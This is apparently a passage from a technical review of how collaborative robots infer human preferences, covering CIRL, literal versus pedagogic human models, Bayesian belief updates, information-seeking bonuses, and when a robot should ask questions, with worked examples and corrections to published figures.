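The formula in their appendix sums the rewards over the robot's actions without dividing by the number of actions. Taken literally, this multiplies β by four in the clearing task, so a simulated expected-reward human with β = 1 would be much less noisy than an optimistic one with the same β. This makes no difference for a perfectly rational human.

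In both models, the person considers only the current step. A pedagogic person also considers what the robot will learn from the action. Suppose the rack holds a pot and a glass on each of three days, there is time for one action a day, and the robot wrongly believes that the person prefers the glass. If the person tries to take the pot on the first day, the robot will wait, but after seeing the attempt it will help on the other two days. Someone who prefers the pot earns a reward of 3 a day by taking the glass, or 9 in total. Trying to take the pot each day earns 0 on the first day and 6 on each of the other two, or 12 in total.

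Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, turned this into a formula for CIRL:

P(a_h) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_r, a_h; θ))

Q is the best total the team can expect if the person's preference is θ, the robot's belief is b and the two of them take these actions now. It consists of the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next one, when the robot will have a new belief b′. The new belief comes from Bayes' rule, using the same formula as the likelihood:

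b′(θ) ∝ P(a_h | s, b, a_r; θ) · b(θ)

The definition is circular because how the robot should interpret an action depends on which people would choose it, and their choices depend on how the robot will interpret the action. Fisac and colleagues resolve this by working backwards from the last step and finding, at each step, a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

One example is a cooking task with two recipes. Both need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but the salad also needs spinach, and the soup needs the tomatoes puréed. The person wants soup, and the robot starts by expecting salad. On the second turn, the person does nothing. Someone who wanted salad, and knew that the robot was watching for signs of which recipe they wanted, would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers soup. A robot that assumes the person acts as if the robot already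 knew the recipe sees the same actions and infers the wrong recipe.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where a person deliberately gives up a turn to signal what they want. A sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, and a soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing, even though preparing bread would be useful, because bread fits both recipes. The robot then infers a sandwich, since a person who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

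With four recipes and β = 5, Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot and pedagogic human cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard IRL robot and a human who ignored the robot's inferences. With β = 1, where the human's choices are very noisy, the figures were 29% and 24%, so such a person gains little from trying to teach. Each robot was paired with the kind of human it was designed for, so these comparisons measure what the pair gains from a shared convention. The pragmatic robot's half of that convention may bring no benefit with a partner who doesn't follow it.

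There may also be more than one convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue button who wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for the red object works if both partners expect it. People tend to match the colors, but this choice doesn't follow from the equations.

The pedagogic model also takes far more computation than the optimistic model, which needs only the largest of four numbers for each human action. An earlier exact method for CIRL considered every rule that assigns a human action to each possible preference. The clearing task has 24 preferences and four actions, so there are 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) rules at each step. Malik and colleagues avoid listing these rules by working out the person's choice from the robot's planned responses. With three recipes and two ingredients, this cut the computing time from more than six minutes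 to about a tenth of a second.

Because both partners move at the same time in ICPL, Zhao and colleagues had to sum Q over all the robot's possible actions to use the pedagogic model. They chose the optimistic model for their own robot. They describe this model as a kind of teaching too, because a person who acts as if the robot will do its part shows the robot what that part is. But an optimistic person never considers what the robot currently believes, and wouldn't use a turn just to correct those beliefs.

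### The Bayesian Learner update

Zhao and colleagues' robot, the Bayesian Learner, starts by assigning equal probability to every candidate preference and updates these probabilities after each action the person takes.

In the earlier example with one plate and one glass left, the person could be human A, who gets 2 from the plate and 9 from the glass, or human B, who gets 6 from the plate and 4 from the glass. The robot gets 3 from the plate and 5 from the glass, and each item earns 2 for the task. The person takes the glass.

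For each candidate, the robot first computes the best-case reward of each human action, meaning the team's reward if the robot makes the best reply. These rewards are the totals from the earlier comparison of plans.

| Candidate | Person takes the glass | Person takes the plate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 11 | Glass |
| B | 11 | 15 | Plate |

It then replaces the best-case rewards with a score. An action scores λ if it is best under that candidate and 1 − λ if it isn't, with λ = 0.9 in all the main experiments. The glass scores 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B.

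The likelihood of the action is proportional to exp(β · score). With β = 1, this is exp(0.9) = 2.46 for A and exp(0.1) = 1.11 for B. Multiplying by the prior of 0.50 and rescaling so the beliefs add up to 1 gives 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B.

Every action that fits only one of the two candidates multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(0.8), or about 2.23. If the next two loads end with the same choice and the person takes the glass each time, the belief in A grows like this:

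| Glasses taken | Odds for A | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4.95 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 11.02 | 0.92 |

The Bayesian Learner's belief does not change when an action is best under both candidate preferences or under neither. For example, Human C slightly prefers the glass but should take the plate for the team's sake, and so should someone with C's two values swapped. When C takes the plate, the plain Boltzmann model raises the belief in the swapped values to 0.57, while the Bayesian Learner keeps it at 0.50.

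Zhao and colleagues introduced the threshold for cases like this. In their example, one candidate gives two actions best-case rewards of 1 and 3, and another gives them 2 and 3. The person takes the action worth 3. The plain model assigns that choice a probability of 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.73 under the second, so it treats the choice as evidence for the first. But a person who maximises reward would choose the same action in either case, so they want the robot to learn nothing from the choice.

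The threshold makes the robot cautious. Without it, a single glass would raise the belief in A from 0.50 to 0.98, and a single plate afterwards would lower it to 0.27. With it, the belief rises to 0.69 and returns to 0.50, so one careless grab misleads the robot less. The update also stays the same if the designer multiplies all three rewards by ten, whereas in the plain model the same change would make the person look ten times more reliable.

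The drawback is that the robot ignores how many points a mistake loses. It treats passing up 5 points the same as passing up a tenth of a point, although people presumably make the smaller mistake more often. The robot can still learn something about the strength of a preference by comparing it with its own 2-point gain from having the glass.

The values of λ and β matter only through the product β(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 here. At λ = 0.6 the product is 0.2, and the robot would need 11 glasses instead of three for its belief to pass 0.9. Zhao and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.6 to 1.0 with a noisy optimistic partner and found no effect on their robot's performance. This is plausible, since λ changes how fast the leading candidate gains probability but not which candidate leads.

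If only the person's own values mattered, each action in the clearing task would be the best one under 6 of the 24 candidates. Seeing an action once would raise the robot's belief that the true candidate is one of those six from 25% to 43%. Seeing the same choice again in the same state would raise that belief further, but it would not help the robot distinguish between the six. To do that, the robot has to see what the person chooses once their favourite object is gone.

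### Dividing over candidates or over actions

The published algorithm has an odd step. It divides exp(β · score) by a total taken over the candidates:

Z = Σ exp(β · score of this action under θ), adding over all θ

In the example with A and B, this gives 2.46 / 3.56 = 0.69 and 1.11 / 3.56 = 0.31. These add up to 1 across the candidates, but the probabilities of actions should add up to 1 across the actions the person could have taken, separately for each candidate.

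Dividing by Z does not change the robot's belief, because Z is the same for every candidate preference and cancels when the robot rescales. The missing division over actions does change it. If several actions are equally good under a candidate, its probability is split among them, so observing any one of them should count less in that candidate's favor, but the published update counts it as if it were the only good action.

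Suppose the robot has no preference, the person can take only a glass or a plate, and the two candidates are that the person wants the glasses or doesn't mind. Taking a glass is a best action under both candidates, so it scores 0.9 under both, and the belief that the person wants the glasses stays at 0.50 even after ten glasses in a row. If each action's score is instead divided by the total for both actions, the probability of taking a glass is 0.69 if the person wants the glasses and 0.50 if they don't mind. Each glass then multiplies the odds that the person wants them by 1.38, and after ten glasses the belief is 0.96.

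Most people would take ten glasses in a row as evidence of a preference, so the published update is too weak here. It also lowers the inference ceiling in the block-building task. With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, a block at the side would leave the belief at 0.2 instead of raising it to as much as 0.33.

The two methods give the same beliefs if each candidate has exactly one best action. This is true in many states of the clearing task, but ties occur in others because the robot's four values are the person's values in a different order. For example, if the robot gets 8 and 9 from the two heavy objects and a candidate gets 9 and 8, the individual rewards for each joint lift add up to 17. With four possible actions, the probability of a candidate with a single best action should then rise by a factor of 1.23, relative to the tied candidate, each time the person makes a choice that both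 predict.

The threshold limits the effect of the omission. Without it, the score would be the best-case reward, and a candidate whose rewards were all large would gain from anything the person did.

When predicting the person's next action, the same algorithm does divide probability among the possible actions. With four actions and one clear favourite, it expects the person to choose the favourite 43% of the time and each of the others 19%. The robot therefore plans as if its partner were very unreliable, even if the real partner never makes a mistake.

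When a model divides probability among actions, its predictions depend on how the actions are counted. With a rack of three identical glasses and one plate, it predicts that a person with no preference will take a glass 75% of the time if each item counts as an action, but 50% of the time if "take a glass" counts as one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* avoids this problem by treating actions with equivalent results as a single action, and a kitchen robot would need a similar rule.

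### Learning from actions and buttons together

Candon and colleagues call their method for the pizza task PIE, short for preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback. The implicit feedback is the person's own actions, and the explicit feedback is the person's presses of two buttons. PIE converts both into the same form, a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones.

When the person acts, PIE accepts that action and rejects everything else the person could have done in that state. When the person presses the button for acceptable behaviour, PIE accepts what the robot just did and rejects the robot's other options. The button for unacceptable behaviour does the reverse. If the person presses neither button, PIE records only the person's own action.

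Each record has a likelihood, which is the accepted actions' share of the total:

P = Σ B(a) over accepted actions / Σ B(a) over accepted and rejected actions

B(a) = exp(β · (goal reward of a + γ · w · φ(a)))

The symbols w, φ and γ have the same meaning as in the pizza task's reward. The formula uses the person's rewards and features for the person's own actions, and the robot's for button presses. The two kinds of feedback can have different values of β, since someone may be more careful with the pizza than with the buttons.

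Suppose the only feature is putting the cheese on before the sauce, all goal rewards are equal, and β and γ are 1. The person can add cheese or sauce, and the robot can pass cheese, pass sauce or wait.

| Event | Accepted | Rejected | P if w = 0 | P if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person adds cheese first | Add cheese | Add sauce | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Robot passes cheese, person presses "acceptable" | Pass cheese | Pass sauce, wait | 0.33 | 0.58 |
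| Robot passes sauce, person presses "unacceptable" | Pass cheese, wait | Pass sauce | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Multiplying the three gives 0.11 for w = 0 and 0.33 for w = 1, so a preference for cheese first explains the session about three times as well. The complaint contributes least, because it rules out one action without showing which of the others the person wanted.

One weakness of the method is that it treats pressing "acceptable" as choosing the robot's action over all its alternatives. This is accurate for Candon and colleagues' simulated human, which presses it only when the robot has taken the best possible action, but a real person might press it for any tolerable action.

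PIE finds the weights by gradient ascent, which starts with a set of random guesses and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the log-likelihood. For the person's first action, the slope is the action's cheese feature, which is 1, minus the average cheese feature that the current guess predicts. The slope is 0.50 at w = 0 and 0.27 at w = 1, so the guess moves more slowly as w increases. After each new record, PIE resumes from the previous guesses and uses their updated average as its estimate.

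Candon and colleagues call the collection of guesses a belief, but unlike the Bayesian Learner's belief, it isn't Bayesian. The prior only determines where each guess starts, and every guess then moves towards the weights that best fit the feedback. The spread of the guesses mainly shows which features the feedback hasn't covered.

PIE's model of the person is simpler than the other three. It assumes that people choose actions for their immediate reward, without anticipating the robot's response. This is reasonable when roles are fixed, because the robot affects the person mostly through which ingredients are on the table, and the set of available actions already reflects that. The assumption would fail for the pot and the glass, where the right choice depends on whether the robot will help.

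*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses both actions and speech to infer a person's goal. If someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil, the robot infers that they probably want pasta and fetches some. The method doesn't need a fixed list of dishes, whereas PIE needs the features that might matter to be specified in advance.

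### Someone who likes to chop

The weights that PIE shares between the partners rest on an assumption that the person's preferences for the two team members are aligned.

PIE can misjudge a person who enjoys chopping vegetables but hates watching the robot do it. It raises w, the weight for chopping, each time the person chops and lowers it each time the person objects to the robot's chopping. If each partner can either chop or do one other thing, there are as many objections as chops, and both kinds of feedback have the same β, the best fit is w = 0. PIE would wrongly treat the person as indifferent to both their own chopping and the robot's.

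A worse outcome is more likely, because the person chops often but presses a button to object only occasionally. With three chops and one objection, the best fit is w = ln 3, or about 1.1. The robot infers that it should chop because it treats the person's own chopping as evidence for that preference. It would stop only if objections outnumbered the person's chops.

A designer could represent this person correctly by adding separate features for "the human chops" and "the robot chops". But then the robot could learn what the person wants it to do only from the buttons, not from the person's own chopping.

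An ICPL robot would also fail this test, though less badly. It would learn that the person enjoys chopping, and would probably hand over the knife if only one carrot were left. If there were a bag of carrots, it might chop alongside the person, because its human term can't represent their dislike of watching it chop.

### Literal or pedagogic

A robot's choice of human model matters most when the model is wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which wrong model is safer. A literal human simply pursues the objective, while a pedagogic human acts to teach the robot the objective. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes the human is pedagogic.

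In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and watches a person walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If grass is allowed, a literal human chooses grass half of the time and pavement the other half, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees the person take the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot's belief that grass is forbidden rises to two thirds, and a pragmatic robot's rises to 1. If the person was pedagogic, the literal robot is less sure than it should be. If the person was literal, the pragmatic robot may be certain of something false, and no later evidence can change a belief of exactly 1.

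Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always rank in this order, from best to worst, though some may tie:

1. Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human
2. Literal robot, pedagogic human
3. Literal robot, literal human
4. Pragmatic robot, literal human

The three-line proof applies to any game in which both players get the same payoff. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with that human. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, because the pedagogic human's teaching is designed to help that robot. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so the pragmatic robot does no better with that human. The block-building results given earlier follow this order, at 100%, 80%, 80% and 60%.

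One mistake ranks worse than the other, but which robot to build depends on how many people teach and how much each mistake lowers performance. In the block-building case, the pragmatic robot gains 20 points with people who teach and loses 20 with people who don't, so it does better on average if more than half of people teach.

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on recorded behaviour. Sixty people had moved through small grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. In one condition, people were asked only to score well. In the other, they knew that a learner would see their route, and they earned the learner's points as a bonus. People in this second condition visited several safe colours and looped over them. The robots had to infer from the routes which of eight reward functions was true.

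The literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic robot even with people who were trying to teach. Its lead wasn't statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot's clear advantage with simulated teachers had disappeared. Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead in this simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

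Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour, which predicted the teachers' actions much better, and the robot's inferences were no better. They show with a small example that a model can predict actions better and still infer preferences worse. In kitchen terms, three observations come from people who want glasses: two take a glass and one waits. Six come from people who want plates: four take a plate and two wait. One model correctly expects plate-lovers to take plates two thirds of the time. Another wrongly expects them to wait two thirds of the time. The accurate model makes the observed actions four times as likely. But when someone waits, it can't tell who they are, whereas the inaccurate one guesses a plate-lover, which is right in two cases out of three. It therefore gives the true preferences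 a combined probability of 0.148, against 0.125 for the accurate model. (The paper prints a figure for the inaccurate model that would reverse the result, apparently through a wrong exponent.)

The second model infers preferences better in this example because its error happens to offset the robot's incorrect prior, which gives even odds although there are twice as many plate-lovers. With the correct prior, the accurate model would be better at inference as well as prediction, by 0.148 to 0.128. Designers who fit a human model to recorded actions should therefore check its predictions, its inferences, and the prior.

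Other evidence gives more support to the idea that people teach. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with a virtual "student" robot designed to expect teaching and an "observer" robot that wasn't. Many said they behaved the same way with both, and one said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. The student robot did clearly better only with five recipes, the largest number tested, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. But each task had only two steps, and 10 participants had a technical background, so teaching may have come more easily to them than it would to most people.

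Malik and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the person's behaviour matters more than the robot's model of it. Averaged over several robots, teams cooked the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the human taught the robot. When the human acted as if alone, teams succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was rational and 40% if not. A robot trained to expect a rational person acting alone still succeeded every time with a rational teacher, which fits Milli and Dragan's argument for the literal robot.

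In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan by arguing that pragmatic robots give people more control, even when the robots' underlying model is wrong. Their example is the block task, where only the pragmatic robot lets the person get either shape.

Milli and Dragan take people's behaviour as given and count how often the robot is right about what they want, while Lazarski and Fisac ask what people could obtain if they learned how the robot responds. Lazarski and Fisac's argument is strongest where a literal robot would build the same thing whatever the person did, as in the block task with a prior of 0.2. Where the literal robot already responds to each choice, a more sensitive robot would also respond more strongly to mistakes, and they don't measure how people would fare in that case.

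Milli and Dragan suggest helping people to teach robots instead of making robots reason further about people, and they think simpler robots might be easier to teach. The Bayesian Learner is arguably such a robot, since a person who wants the pot only has to reach for it as if help were coming, without working out what the robot currently believes.

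## Choosing actions while still uncertain

A robot that doesn't yet know what its partner wants still has to act at every step, and the action that seems most useful given what it knows is often different from the one that would teach it most about the person. In the clearing task of Zhao and colleagues, every step lowers the team's reward by 1 point, so if the robot stands still to see what the person picks up, the team loses a point and the robot clears nothing. But if the robot acts at once, it may take the item the person wanted most.

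### Planning with a fixed belief

Zhao and colleagues' Bayesian Learner acts on averages. After updating its belief from the person's last action, it gives each pair of actions a value:

Q(s, a_r, a_h, b) = Σ b(θ) · [R(s, a_r, a_h; θ) + γ · V(s′)]

The sum runs over the candidate preferences θ, weighted by the robot's belief b in each. R is the composite team reward for this step, and s′ is the next state. If an action can have several results, the formula averages over them. V(s′) is the most reward the team could get from s′ onward if both partners chose the actions with the best average reward. The robot predicts how likely each human action is and uses these probabilities to choose the robot action with the highest expected Q.

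V uses the belief from the current step, so the robot plans the whole task as though it will never learn anything more. This does no harm at the last choice in a task, because the robot can't use anything it learns afterwards. Earlier in the task, it can cause the robot to miss a chance to learn.

### One cup and three bowls

Zhao and colleagues give an example with one cup and three bowls in a dishwasher. Each item earns the team 1 point. The robot gets 7 points for handling the cup and 4 for a bowl. The person gets 10 for the cup and 4 for a bowl, or the reverse, and the robot assigns equal probability to both. Each partner takes one item per round, and in this example the robot reaches first.

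If the robot takes the cup, the person has only bowls to choose from. With someone who prefers cups, the first round is worth 2 + 7 + 4 = 13 and the second is worth 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. If the robot takes a bowl, someone who prefers cups takes the cup, and the rounds are worth 16 and 10. Someone who prefers bowls takes a bowl either way, which leaves the cup for the robot in the second round.

| Robot's first item | Person prefers cups | Person prefers bowls | Average |
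|---|---|---|---|
| The cup | 23 | 35 | 29 |
| A bowl, then whichever item suits the person's choice | 26 | 35 | **30.5** |

Zhao and colleagues' figure gives totals of 22 and 25 for the person who prefers cups. Totals recomputed from the stated rewards are 23 and 26, but the gap is still 3.

A planner that holds its belief fixed can't find this advantage. Under that belief, the person gets an average of 7 points from either kind of item, so the plan is worth 29 points if the robot ends up with the cup and 26 if the person does. The expected total is therefore at most 29, whichever item the robot takes first. The robot also has a reason to take the cup immediately, because the person might otherwise take it.

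A robot that knew the preference from the start would also average 30.5. The robot loses nothing by watching in this case, because putting away a bowl is useful whoever the partner is.

### A bonus for information

Zhao and colleagues' second robot, the Bayesian Information Seeking Learner, adds a bonus for actions that could teach it something. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief:

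H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely. Entropy starts at about 4.6 bits in the clearing task, which has 24 candidates.

Since both partners choose at the same moment, the robot calculates how much it could learn from the person's choice in the next state. For each possible next state s′, it finds the human action a_h′ that would leave the least entropy, then averages over the states it expects:

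I(b, s, a_r) = H(b) − E[min H(b after a_h′ in s′)]

It then takes the action with the highest expected value of Q + α · I, where α is a switch.

If the robot takes the cup, only bowls are left, so the person's next choice can't change the belief and I is 0. If the robot takes a bowl, the person can still choose between the cup and a bowl. With the Bayesian Learner's cautious update, either choice would raise the probability of one candidate from 0.50 to 0.69 and lower the entropy from 1 to 0.89 bits, so I is 0.11.

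Zhao and colleagues don't expect the person always to take the most informative action. The minimum measures how much the person could reveal, which can be far more than they are likely to reveal. Suppose the robot is already 90% sure that its partner prefers cups. Seeing them take the cup would lower the entropy from 0.47 to 0.28 bits, a larger fall than at even odds. Seeing them take a bowl would raise it to 0.72 bits. Averaged over both choices, weighted by their probability, the expected fall is only 0.04 bits.

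Without the switch, a robot seeking this bonus might keep experimenting long after it had learned enough. The switch turns the bonus off once the most probable candidates all predict the same human action, because telling them apart would no longer help the robot anticipate its partner. (The published formula for α counts the actions on which these candidates agree, which would turn the bonus off when they disagree. The paper's text describes the reverse, which is the only version that makes sense.) With two candidates, the bonus disappears as soon as one is more probable than the other, even if its probability is only 0.69.

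The bonus also has to outweigh any loss in reward, which is measured in points, and with two candidates the bonus can't exceed 1 bit. If the robot expects the person to take the cup half the time and treats its belief as fixed, it values taking a bowl first at 27.5 points, halfway between 26 and 29. That is 1.5 points less than taking the cup. With α at 1, the bonus would be too small to make up the difference, so the robot would need a larger α to make the choice that Zhao and colleagues illustrate.

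Sometimes the robot can learn more about its partner's preferences by doing nothing. In the space battle where the person wants to be the bait more than the robot does, a robot without the bonus immediately moves into the bait position, which forces the person to shoot and hides their preference. With the bonus, the robot waits one turn, sees the person move into the bait position and becomes the shooter.

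### Looking further ahead

Zhao and colleagues describe their information term as myopic. If the partners had to remove a tray before they could reach the cup and bowls, the choice that reveals a preference would be two steps away, and no action would earn a bonus. They argue that the short horizon keeps the robot simple and makes its learning easier for people to follow.

Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot looks four moves ahead and steers towards critical decision points, which are states where different goals require different next actions. At each move it considers only the five most likely actions, so it has up to 5⁴ = 625 sequences to score. Looking six moves ahead would raise that maximum to 15,625.

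The score is higher for sequences that would change the robot's belief and for actions that fit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon or collecting water. Actions that fit many recipes are unlikely to do harm if the robot's guess is wrong. They also complete the steps that the recipes share, so the person soon has to do something that only some recipes need.

In simulations with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, Ghose and colleagues' robot and its partner took 0.70 extra steps per meal, compared with 7.02 when the robot maximised information gain. In a demonstration on a physical robot, one of the researchers made a kale and tomato smoothie. The information-gain robot fetched an onion and took seven extra steps in all, while Ghose and colleagues' robot began with yogurt and water and took one extra step.

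The information-gain robot got some reward for helping with the most likely recipe, but none for actions that would be useful if that recipe was wrong. Favoring generally useful actions isn't enough by itself either. When Ghose and colleagues removed the information term, the robot put off the specific steps that the meal needed. The best actions were both informative and generally useful, like taking a bowl in Zhao and colleagues' example.

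### Solving the game exactly

An exact solution directly calculates how much more reward the robot will earn later by knowing more. An information bonus is a substitute for that calculation. Exact solutions are hard to find because the two partners have different information. In general games of this kind, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL games are easier, because they reduce to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both partners see, but not the person's preference. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "take the cup if you prefer cups, otherwise take a bowl", which the person applies to their own preference. The hidden state includes both the task state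 and the preference, which gives 8 × 24 = 192 combinations in the clearing task.

Because the preference is the only private information, the best plan depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. If two different histories leave the same items in the rack and the same belief, the same plan is best after both. In a general game, each partner may have seen things the other hasn't, so the coordinator would have to track both private histories.

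Let p be the robot's belief that its partner prefers cups. Taking a bowl first and then adapting is worth 26p + 35(1 − p) points, and taking the cup first is worth 23p + 35(1 − p) points. These values already include the benefit of learning, so the robot needs neither a separate bonus for exploring nor a rule for when to switch from exploring to using what it has learned.

The same calculation shows when to stop watching. With a discount factor of 0.9, it costs the robot something to postpone the cup, and the two values become 25p + 33.1(1 − p) and 22p + 33.4(1 − p). The robot should leave the cup unless p is below 0.09. (The 22 and 25 match Zhao and colleagues' figure, so they may have applied this discount.)

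The coordinator still has to choose among 4²⁴ rules at each step of the clearing task. Malik and colleagues avoid this by changing the Bellman update, the calculation that works backwards from the last step and values each plan by what follows it. For a robot plan σ, their version is:

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max V_σ(a_h)(s′, θ)

The maximum is over the human actions a_h, and σ(a_h) is how the robot's plan continues after a_h. The algorithm works backwards, so it has already computed the robot's response to each human action and can find the person's best action separately for each preference. If the robot starts with a bowl and then adapts, someone who prefers cups earns the team 26 by taking the cup and 23 by taking a bowl, so they take the cup. In the clearing task, the algorithm compares 24 × 4 = 96 values for each state and robot plan.

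Malik and colleagues prove that the shortcut still finds an optimal policy. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory at 16 GB, while theirs solved a problem with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. With three ingredients instead of two, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, but theirs took five seconds. Their update also works for people who make mistakes, if it averages over the person's likely actions instead of taking the maximum. But it assumes that people choose with the robot's future responses in mind, which requires them to know the robot's plan.

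The number of robot plans remains a problem. If the robot and the human each have four actions, a two-step plan specifies the robot's first action and its response to each of the four human actions, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. For three steps there are 4²¹, or about 4 × 10¹². The algorithm discards plans that aren't best under any belief, but larger tasks still need approximation. Malik and colleagues adapted a planner that samples possible futures, and their version was the only one of three methods to solve the task with six or seven ingredients within 30,000 samples. AssistanceZero also samples possible futures, using a neural network to guide its search.

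### Asking instead of watching

Asking a question can save a robot several steps of watching, but it interrupts the person. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates this tradeoff for a robot that has failed at something and has a guess about the cause. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. People answer correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right, acting has an expected cost of 11 − 10p and asking has an expected cost of 6 − 1.5p.

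| Chance that the robot is right | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | **5.4** |
| 80% | **3.0** | 4.8 |

The two are equal at 59%. If the penalty for asking a question is 1, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 82% sure, and if the penalty is 10, it should never ask.

Some robots use a simpler test. The cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* asks a question when the entropy of its belief exceeds a threshold for interrupting the person. The threshold is highest just after a question and then falls steadily, to keep the robot from asking too often. In 967 simulated meals, it asked about 1.9 questions per meal. Its mistakes fell from 4.9 per meal without questions to 4.1 with them, and to 3.1 with a larger language model. The robot picks the question it expects to reduce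 entropy most, but it decides whether to interrupt based only on how uncertain it is, so it may ask even when no answer would change what it does next.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses both questions and observation to coordinate people with drones. It reports 51.9% lower interaction costs and 25.4% faster task completion than conventional baselines. The two methods run as separate modes, and the paper leaves for future work a way to switch from observing to asking when the person's behaviour becomes hard to interpret.

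COIL, a system by Vats and colleagues, asks about a preference only if the answer is likely to lower the total cost of the job. In their simulations, a question costs 20, handing an object to the person costs 80, and having the robot move it costs 10. Teaching the robot a new skill costs 50, 100 or 200, depending on the teacher. Dropping or misplacing an object costs 100.

A lesson is worthwhile only if the robot uses the skill often enough. The table gives the cost of dealing with identical mugs, assuming that lessons always succeed and that one question is enough to learn where the mugs go.

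| Mugs | Hand over every mug | Lesson costs 50 | Lesson costs 100 | Lesson costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 130 | 230 |
| 2 | 160 | 90 | 140 | 240 |
| 3 | 240 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 4 | 320 | 110 | 160 | 260 |

At the middle price, the robot should ask for a lesson if at least two mugs are coming, and at the highest price if at least four are.

When there are many kinds of object and some are similar enough to share a skill, this becomes a facility location problem. In the usual version, a company decides which warehouses to open, given the cost of opening each one and of supplying each customer from it. In COIL, the tasks are the customers. A lesson is like a warehouse that is expensive to open but can supply many later tasks, while a handover supplies only one. Fast algorithms for this problem guarantee a solution whose cost is within a known factor of the minimum, and Vats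 and colleagues found the solutions close to optimal in practice.

COIL makes a further check before asking about a preference. Before each task, it computes the cost of its current plan. It then solves the facility location problem again for each answer the person might give and averages the resulting costs, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks the question if this average plus the cost of asking is no higher than the cost of the current plan.

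Suppose the robot can already grip a mug, but doesn't know which of two bins the person prefers. Guessing has an expected cost of 10 + 50 = 60, and asking first has a cost of 20 + 10 = 30, so the robot asks. If there is only one mug and the robot can't grip it, the robot plans to hand it over, at a cost of 80. Knowing the right bin wouldn't change that plan, so asking would only raise the cost to 100.

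Vats and colleagues first tested COIL in a grid world with 15 objects to deliver. C-ADL, the strongest alternative, also plans lessons and handovers but asks whenever its confidence about a preference is low. The information-gain planner chooses queries by how much information they are expected to provide.

| Price of a lesson | COIL | C-ADL | Information gain | COIL's questions | C-ADL's questions |
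|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 631 | 631 | 631 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | **840** | 893 | 974 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 200 | **1,158** | 1,200 | 1,310 | 0.5 | 6.9 |

At the lowest cost setting, the methods tie because teaching the robot to move a single object has the same cost as handing it over. At the highest cost setting, COIL's lead over C-ADL wasn't statistically significant.

COIL also learns from failed lessons. In a simulated packing task, the mugs were too wide for the robot's gripper. After lessons failed, COIL lowered its estimate of the chance that teaching would work and assigned the remaining mugs to the person. When each lesson had a cost of 100, COIL's average cost was 1,722, compared with 1,940 for a version that ignored these failures and 1,990 for C-ADL.

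In four runs of 20 objects on a physical conveyor, COIL's average total penalty was 870 and C-ADL's was 1,075, with each handover adding 50 and each question adding 20. COIL asked an average of 1.5 questions per run, compared with 14 for C-ADL, but gave the person more objects to pack (12.25 compared with 9.75). Its advantage therefore depends heavily on the penalty for a question. If that penalty had been 5 and both robots had behaved the same way, the totals would have been about 848 and 865. Vats and colleagues set the penalties themselves, so the results don't show how much effort real people would have saved.

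COIL requires the list of tasks in advance and assumes that preferences don't change. It also evaluates one question at a time, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

### Guarantees over many rounds

Costs on particular tasks don't show how close a human and an assistant can come to the best possible cooperation. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, define a measure for this called assistance regret. In their repeated game, the assistant sees the human's action before responding, and each of the T rounds has a shared reward between 0 and 1. The regret is:

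Regret = α · (total for the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total the team earned)

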